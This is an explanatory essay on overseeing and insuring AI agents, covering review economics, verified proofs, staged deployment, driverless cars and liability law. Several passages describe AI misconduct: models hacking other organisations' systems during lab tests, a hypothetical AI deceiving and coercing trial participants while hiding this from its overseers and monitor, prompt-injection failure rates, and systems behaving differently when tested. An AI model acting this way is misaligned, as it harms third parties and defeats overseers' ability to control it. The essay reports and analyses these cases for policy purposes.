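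By the formula above, this check was clearly worth making, yet trained professionals with a legal duty to make it didn't. So easy verification isn't enough if it depends on someone remembering to do it. A court or law firm could instead have a program check every citation against a database before accepting a document. This would catch invented cases, but a lawyer would still have to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument.

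Code has the opposite problem, because there is so much of it. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as before, so each line gets less human attention unless they also spend eight times as long on review. Automated tests find many of the errors that make a program crash or return the wrong result. But a test finds only what its author thought to look for, so a program can pass every test and still leave a customer database open to anyone who knows the address.

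### Rules that require a human

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they can make matters worse. People mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, so the requirement does little to protect the public. It still provides reassurance, which lets an agency adopt a system that would otherwise look too unreliable or unjust to use, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. When the system fails, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

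The Idaho officials who felt unable to question a faulty benefits formula were a safeguard of this kind.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public should then be able to review the agency's case. This seems right, and agencies could still keep weak reviewers. Someone whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud is better off with an official who overturns one mistake in three than with no reviewer, but the agency can't cite that official as the reason the system is safe.

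*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that putting a person in front of a military AI system creates "a false sense of security". Human intervention can sometimes make an automated system more dangerous. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more precisely and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely, and they remain responsible for the aircraft.

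Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view on economic grounds. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Usually, either the person starts approving actions without properly checking them, or a competitor wins the business with a less safe system that skips the approvals. They prefer audits, which assess a system's performance before deployment or at intervals, and monitoring, which calls in a person when something looks abnormal.

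Both have drawbacks. An auditor who closely examines 100 random payments will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time if the agent's error rate is 0.1%, so a clean audit of that size is weak evidence. Monitoring depends on an alarm that detects the abnormal case, which raises Bainbridge's question of who watches the alarm. Still, an auditor with an afternoon to check a few dozen payments has time to phone suppliers, unlike a clerk with two minutes per payment.

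Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act also bars anyone, with some exceptions, from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

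Being aware of overtrust does little to prevent it, as Jon McNeill's inattentive drive with Autopilot showed. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a good manual and a stop button. Article 26 is more useful because it requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

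The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers falls into neither category, so the company in our example will have to decide for itself how to check it.

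### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics has recently shown how strong verification can be. Written versions of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person reading ten pages an hour, forty hours a week, would need twelve years to finish them, and would reach the half-hour limit on vigilance within the first five pages.

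Alpöge released it instead as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. It applies the same rules to every step, whether the author was a famous mathematician or a language model. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who posted *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the release, had an independently written kernel check the full proof in about 28 minutes.

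People still had to ask the right questions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the second and third. They can make the fourth very unlikely, because a proof that exploits a bug in one kernel should fail in another that different people wrote in a different programming language. Engineers want this kind of redundancy from independent checks but seldom get it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several separately written kernels accepted the proof, and that dozens of people compiled the code and got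 the same result.

Only people can answer the first question. For the hypothesis itself, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge's release also proves a generalized version for a family of related functions, for which it supplies its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a condition requires a quantity to be strictly greater than zero. If it read "zero or greater", the statement would cover extra points where the function is zero, and it would be false. A reader has to notice such details, but there are only twenty-odd lines, so a few careful people can spend a whole day on them.

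So Lean reduces what people have to check from 17 million lines to about twenty, but it doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is using AI to help write a guide for human readers. The second draft is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen steps on trust from the Lean code. His page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records another full set of checks.

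Putting an argument into Lean used to be so laborious that mathematicians rarely tried it with new results. AI has made it much easier. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI needed another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra to produce and verify a Lean version of its published proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

The same method works for some software. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Testing could not show this, because nobody can try every possible file.

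### Why most work has no such checker

Compression suits this treatment because the requirement is easy to state: unpacking a compressed file must give back the original. For most work, nobody can state an equivalent requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a legal filing, which has no single correct answer because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. A program can confirm that the cited cases exist, but it can't prove that the argument is good.

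Other work has a correct answer that depends on facts outside the computer. For example, a supplier either delivered 400 chairs or didn't. A program can prove that the delivery record lists 400, but if the driver signed for a half-empty lorry, the payment will be wrong even though the proof is valid. In medicine, the correct answer may not be known for years, or ever if the patient moves away.

People can also specify the wrong rule precisely. A company might use a program to guarantee that the agent never pays the same document number twice. The reminder that caused the double payment of €8,400 had a new document number, so this rule would have let it through. A rule that compared the supplier, order and amount would have stopped it, but would also delay legitimate payments to a supplier who bills the same amount every month under one standing order. Someone has to know the business well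 enough to choose between these rules and to notice when the choice is out of date. An output that a system had optimised to get past the rules would be even harder to catch.

The company can still borrow the division of labour that made the Riemann proof checkable. Programs can check every payment against the rules the company can state exactly, such as that an order exists, the amounts agree, and the bank account hasn't changed since last month. The clerk then has to properly investigate only the payments that break a rule and a small random sample. Thirty payments at twenty minutes each take ten hours instead of 33, and twenty minutes is long enough to ring the warehouse and ask about the chairs.

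## How should deployers decide how much autonomy to allow?

If the clerk investigates only a small random sample and the payments that break a rule, the agent makes all the other payments alone, so the company has to decide which payments it can leave to the agent. The overtrust program recommends calibrated deployment, in which a system gains autonomy only as it shows that it performs well enough for a given use. Companies already treat employees this way. A new buyer might be allowed to order stationery in the first month and a lorry a few years later.

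### Assistants and systems that act alone

The Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability want companies to set thresholds that an agent must meet before release. They recommended this to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

The researchers start by distinguishing augmentation from automation. In augmentation, a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with a coding assistant. In automation, the output is the final action, as when an AI customer service agent grants a refund by itself. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but the researchers would not accept it as an autonomous system.

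The researchers therefore want companies to set minimum levels of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before moving an agent out of its sandbox, a test environment where its actions have no real effects. These levels should depend on the use, so a chatbot that handles customers' money needs to be more consistent and safer than a research assistant that only employees use. Aviation certification similarly sets reliability targets according to how bad a failure would be. In March 2026 the researchers judged that no agent came close to the reliability of 99.9% or more that autonomous work in critical infrastructure would probably require.

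Inconsistency can become a security problem. In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. If the airline's policy forbids the refund, a customer can keep asking until the agent grants it. Something similar happened in 2024 with a simpler system, New York City's government chatbot, which gave ten journalists differing wrong answers to the same question.

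The Princeton proposal gives no numbers for the individual dimensions, so each company has to work out its own from how much harm a failure would do. It also allows assistants to be less reliable because it assumes a reviewer will catch their mistakes, but reviewers often miss them. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its reviewer catches 40% of the errors, the two together are right at most 94% of the time.

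### When to skip review

A company can skip review of a payment when

*p* × *L* < *k*

where *p* is again the chance of an error, *L* the loss if it goes through and *k* the cost of a review. Suppose the agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, a review costs $1, and a wrong payment loses the full amount. For a $500 invoice, the expected loss is 0.001 × $500 = $0.50, so the company should skip the review. For a $50,000 invoice, the expected loss is $50, and a $1 review is a bargain. The two costs are equal at $1,000.

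This rule assumes that review catches every error. If the clerk catches only some, a review prevents only that share of the expected loss. This hardly changes the decision for the $50,000 invoice, since a $1 review pays for itself as long as the clerk catches more than 2% of errors.

But the rule can mislead a company whose clerk is bad at catching errors. Reviews by such a clerk are worth less, so a company following the rule is more likely to skip them, even though the agent is no safer. A clerk who catches 40% of errors leaves an expected loss of $30 on every $50,000 invoice. If a $10 phone call to the supplier would catch 95% of errors, the remaining loss would be $2.50, so the company should pay for the call. If no affordable check works, the company may have to keep the agent away from large invoices.

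People who do the job by hand make errors too. If a clerk used to get 0.5% of payments wrong, an agent that gets 0.1% wrong is an improvement even without review, provided its errors are no more expensive. A company that demands near perfection from the agent may be keeping a worse system in place.

### Showing that failures are rare

The company can apply the rule only if it knows *p*, and a small *p* is hard to establish. Suppose the agent makes *n* payments without an error. If its true error rate were *p* and errors were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

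*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 payments without an error.

Together, the bound and the review rule give a schedule for extending the agent's autonomy. After *n* clean payments, the company can treat the error rate as at most 3/*n*, so it can skip review for invoices smaller than *k* × *n* / 3. The table is based on a review cost of $1 and 300 invoices a week.

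| Payments without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Largest invoice to pay without review | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $100 | 1 week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 10 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $10,000 | Almost 2 years |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | $50,000 | Almost 10 years |

The schedule is cautious because the true rate is probably well below the upper bound. Even so, a company of this size would in practice keep reviewing its $50,000 invoices for as long as it uses the agent.

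A good agent can also fail such a test. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 payments. After one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs roughly 47,000 payments to show the same rate.

A payment counts as clean only if someone would have noticed an error. If the clerk catches 40% of errors and finds none in 30,000 payments, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The company could examine every payment thoroughly during the trial, but at twenty minutes each, 30,000 payments would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work.

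The trials must also resemble later use. Running the same 300 invoices a hundred times produces 30,000 results but covers only 300 invoices. A system's record on invoices from small domestic suppliers is weak evidence of how it will handle those from large foreign ones, and a new version of the model may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Fraudsters look for whatever the trials left out. The results would also be misleading if the system behaved differently when tested.

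Published benchmarks are far too small to show 99.9% accuracy. In the Princeton tests, even a perfect score on all 825 runs of the general assistant questions would give an upper bound of about 0.36% on the error rate, well above the 0.1% that 99.9% accuracy allows. Rabanser and colleagues advise deployers to build evaluations from their own data.

Reducing the loss from an error is often quicker than proving that errors are rare. In the review rule, halving *L* has the same effect as halving *p*. If holding payments overnight lets the company recover nine out of ten wrong ones, the hold cuts the expected loss tenfold, and the company can verify in an afternoon that it works.

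### What driverless cars show

Driverless taxis are the best-documented attempt to extend autonomy in steps. A passenger can't approve every turn, so once the company removes the safety driver, the car acts alone in a task where errors can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares four companies developing self-driving cars and concludes that safety helped cause market success. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, deployed conservatively and published data voluntarily, and it had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as beta testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

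Recent data support the claim that Waymo's cars are safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's own figures, from September 2026, cover 271 million miles. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo counted 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) reports an even wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists and calls the results promising, but cautions that they depend on the method.

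With this many crashes, chance can't explain the difference. The harder problem is comparing Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The comparison also depends on whether one uses total crashes or crashes per mile. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that its rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

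The evidence on deaths is thinner. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/*n* rule a company would need almost 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Waymo's 271 million miles would be only about enough even if they had involved no deaths.

These distances show a weakness in the idea of proving a system safe before release. Waymo could not have collected this evidence in advance, because no other trial fully resembles a driverless taxi ride. It could only expand in steps small enough to limit the damage from a bad surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-driving took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could grow. If Waymo's figures are right, that caution also led to more crashes, because people kept driving themselves in the meantime.

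The claim about market success is plausible but rests on four companies, which differed in more than their attitude to safety. Waymo, for example, had a very rich parent company. Cruise is the best evidence for the claim, because its revoked licence directly links poor safety to commercial failure. Tesla fits less well, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how much its attitude to safety will hurt its business.

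The Cruise case also depended on a regulator that could take away a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played a small but helpful role, and contrast cars with social media, where market forces did not reward safety. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace. If an AI agent sends a tactless email or buys an overpriced ticket, the harm is probably harder to trace than in a car crash but easier than with a social media feed.

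### Agents with access to a user's accounts

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot runs on its own cloud computer, can browse the web and works with over 4,000 other apps. OpenAI's chief executive compares using one to delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases through users' connected accounts, and that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

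Their main competitor is Muse, a personal agent from Meta. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, and warned that regulators might act too late if adoption sped up. Access to 10 million people's inboxes and payment cards is consequential, even though a single purchase rarely is.

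Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, follow some of the overtrust program's advice. When nobody is using a dot, it looks for ways to help by reading the connected apps with tools that can't change anything (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

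Reynar quotes one of OpenAI's examples, in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. This is augmentation, and the tester is unusually well placed to review the invoice because a freelancer knows what the work was and what it should cost. Someone who approves forty routine requests a week is closer to the invoice clerk's position.

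OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, on an agent that used a web browser, lists mistakes that are hard to reverse as a risk and describes confirmation prompts before critical actions. By July 2025, when OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, a successor could also run code and reach files in services such as Google Drive.

These documents describe controls, which limit the damage an agent can do. To decide what to let an agent do alone, a user also needs to know how often it sends the wrong email or buys the wrong thing in ordinary use. OpenAI and others have published figures on related questions, but these are only a partial substitute for that error rate.

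One such figure concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make an agent act against its user's wishes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, and more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. An agent that reads its user's email is exposed to attacks through outside content. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at 0.05% per attempt, 2,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Dots launched on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so the rates may not carry over.

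GPT-6 Astra's results also varied from run to run in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*'s coding tests. This is reason to doubt that a dot will handle a difficult job the same way twice, though booking a restaurant is much easier than those tasks.

Some press coverage drew on weaker evidence. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that Dots stumbled in their live launch demonstration, which raised questions about their reliability. We can learn almost nothing about how often Dots fail from a single demonstration. OpenAI's treatment of its next model is more relevant. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before the Dots launch, so it was willing to hold back a model even with a product launch imminent.

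OpenAI released Dots in stages, starting with its more expensive plans and reaching subscribers on the $20 plan nine weeks later. Whether this was calibrated deployment depends on what the company measured in those weeks and whether a bad result would have stopped the expansion. A rollout can also be gradual because computing power is scarce.

The companies can measure rare failures much more easily than their users can. Someone who makes ten purchases a week through an agent needs 30 weeks to reach 300, and by the schedule above, a clean record would then justify skipping a $1 check only on purchases below $100. If 10 million people each had an agent do one thing a day, their agents would complete 30,000 actions in under five minutes. The company would still have to find out which actions were wrong, perhaps by asking a random sample of users, but it could then publish error rates for each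 kind of task. Until users have those rates, they have good reason to keep approval switched on for any action that could cause them a serious loss or be hard to undo.

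## Can liability make AI companies take enough care?

A company that sells an agent has to spend money to measure the agent's errors, and more to fix them. If the losses fall on users, which economists call a negative externality, the company has little financial reason to do either. Liability makes the company pay for the harm, so preventing it saves the company money.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, so it is worth spending up to $100 million on a precaution that removes the risk. A developer that would have to pay for all the harm has good reason to spend that much. But a developer with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion. Its expected loss is only 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million, and a precaution that costs more than that is a bad deal for its shareholders. In general, the most a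 firm has reason to spend is

*p* × min(*L*, *A*)

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *L* is its size and *A* is what the firm owns.

Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Such a firm undervalues precautions that make a disaster smaller. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening, better containment that cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion would be worth $50 million to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way.

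### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that courts compare the cost of a precaution with the chance of the harm times its size. If that product is $100 million, a developer that skips a $60 million precaution is negligent. If the only available precaution costs $150 million, the developer may skip it and owes the victims no compensation.

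Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. He wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. A solvent developer still wouldn't buy the $150 million precaution, because paying for the harm is cheaper on average, but it would owe the victims compensation.

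The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when nobody knows how to make a technology safe. To win a negligence case, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. As Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, not building the system doesn't count as one under current US law. A developer that follows established practice is therefore unlikely to be held liable and has little reason to look for better precautions. Under strict liability, it also pays for the accidents that established practice fails to prevent, so safety research can save it money.

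Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But it could also discourage some projects whose benefits exceed their risks, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Weil accepts that AI may benefit people who don't pay for it, but thinks governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of excusing developers from paying for the harm.

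Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. A manufacturer can therefore owe compensation even if its engineers were careful. In the United States, courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which raises many of the same questions as a negligence claim.

### How courts have treated people who relied on AI

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount and didn't get it.

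In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

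The principle is good but a weak deterrent. If one misled customer in a hundred brings a claim like this, the chatbot's error costs the airline about C$8 per misled customer.

Courts expect professionals to check much more. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT's invented cases, and OpenAI paid nothing. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, two law firms had to pay about $31,000 after filing a brief with invented citations. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, had found the brief persuasive until he looked up the cases. Lawyers have filed invented citations in hundreds of cases since *Mata*, so fines have not ended the practice, though they may have reduced it.

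In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. About $43 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

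In February, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt non-standard features in cars. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million.

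Without punitive damages, Tesla would owe only a third of the compensation for a crash that better monitoring of the driver's attention might have prevented. The appeal will therefore greatly affect how much the case deters other manufacturers.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame, even with little control over what it did, while the company behind it escapes much of the blame. She compares the way this person protects the technology to the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

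In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for lacking adequate ways to address its operators' automation complacency.

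Tesla came close to advertising a moral crumple zone in 2016. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a promotional video from that year that told viewers the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage of the car driving itself later turned out to be staged.

The person who checks an AI's work sometimes deserves the blame for its mistakes. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without looking up the cases it cites had the time, information and authority to do better, but a clerk with two minutes per invoice often doesn't. If the clerk's employer can blame the clerk for every wrong payment, it has less reason to allow more time for checking or to buy a better AI agent.

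### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault if a defect causes damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, so a victim could argue that the manufacturer should have expected people to stop paying attention.

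Several of the rules help victims of complex systems:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.
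- A manufacturer can't escape liability because someone else also contributed to the damage. A family like Naibel Benavides's could therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover a share from the driver.

These rules partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that uncertainty about causes weakens liability. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. If a personal agent destroys someone's family photos, the owner may have a claim. A company that pays an invoice twice has no claim under the directive, and neither would Moffatt for an overpriced ticket. They would have to rely on contracts or other national law.

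Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence could especially help an AI developer whose system fails in a way that no existing test detects.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims, including companies, to prove claims based on fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

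In the United States, state law governs most injury claims. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their tools, if the developers publish enough about how the tools work. Lummis's bill would leave a doctor or lawyer responsible for checking the output. That is reasonable for a legal citation, but much less so for a diagnosis the doctor has no practical way to verify. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

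### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could solve much of the problem of judgment-proof firms. Suppose the law required the developer with $1 billion in assets to carry $10 billion of cover. A fair premium for the 1% risk would be about $100 million, plus the insurer's costs. If a precaution halved the risk and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall by about $50 million. This would give the developer a reason to take precautions even against harm that exceeds its assets.

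This works only if the premium reflects how careful the developer is. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points to the fees American nuclear operators paid for government protection against large claims. The fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that let general liability policies exclude harm caused by generative AI. A business that buys such a policy may wrongly think it is covered. Exclusions can also encourage caution, since a company may think harder about using an AI agent if it has to pay for accidents itself, but victims are worse off if the company can't pay.

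There is also a limit to what private insurers can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether leading AI companies could survive a judgment of about $20 billion, a figure chosen because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of it. A $1 trillion disaster would cost fifty times as much.

### Does the EU AI Act cover tests inside laboratories?

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The Act doesn't compensate victims, but it lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

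Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A Commission official took a different view, saying the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during a test but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked, has customers in the EU.

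The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exclusion may not apply to these agents. The Act defines such testing as testing a system outside a laboratory for its intended purpose in order to gather data, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers a more promising argument for applying the Act inside AI companies. Under the Act, a system enters service when a provider supplies it "for own use in the Union". If a company builds a model into a system that its European staff use, the exemption arguably no longer applies, even if no customer sees the system. A separate exemption covers systems made solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads it narrowly. An experiment that deliberately gives a small model a hidden flaw might qualify, but work to improve a commercial product probably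 would not.

This argument might still not cover the hacks. A company could be testing a model that nobody uses yet, or using one only in California, and it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The Commission has a stronger case if the Act already covered the model for other reasons, because the Act's duties to manage systemic risks then apply throughout the model's life, including development before release. Pistillo concludes that it is still an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

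Legislators could settle much of this by changing the law. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should extend the Act to risks during testing. California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help a company hacked by an escaped model, because it compensates only individuals. The company could still sue under ordinary national law, which has no general exemption for tests.

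Victims also have to know what happened. Speaking to The Next Web about the OpenAI incident, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

### Punishing near misses

Suing after a catastrophe is useless if the company is bankrupt or the courts no longer function. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

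Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

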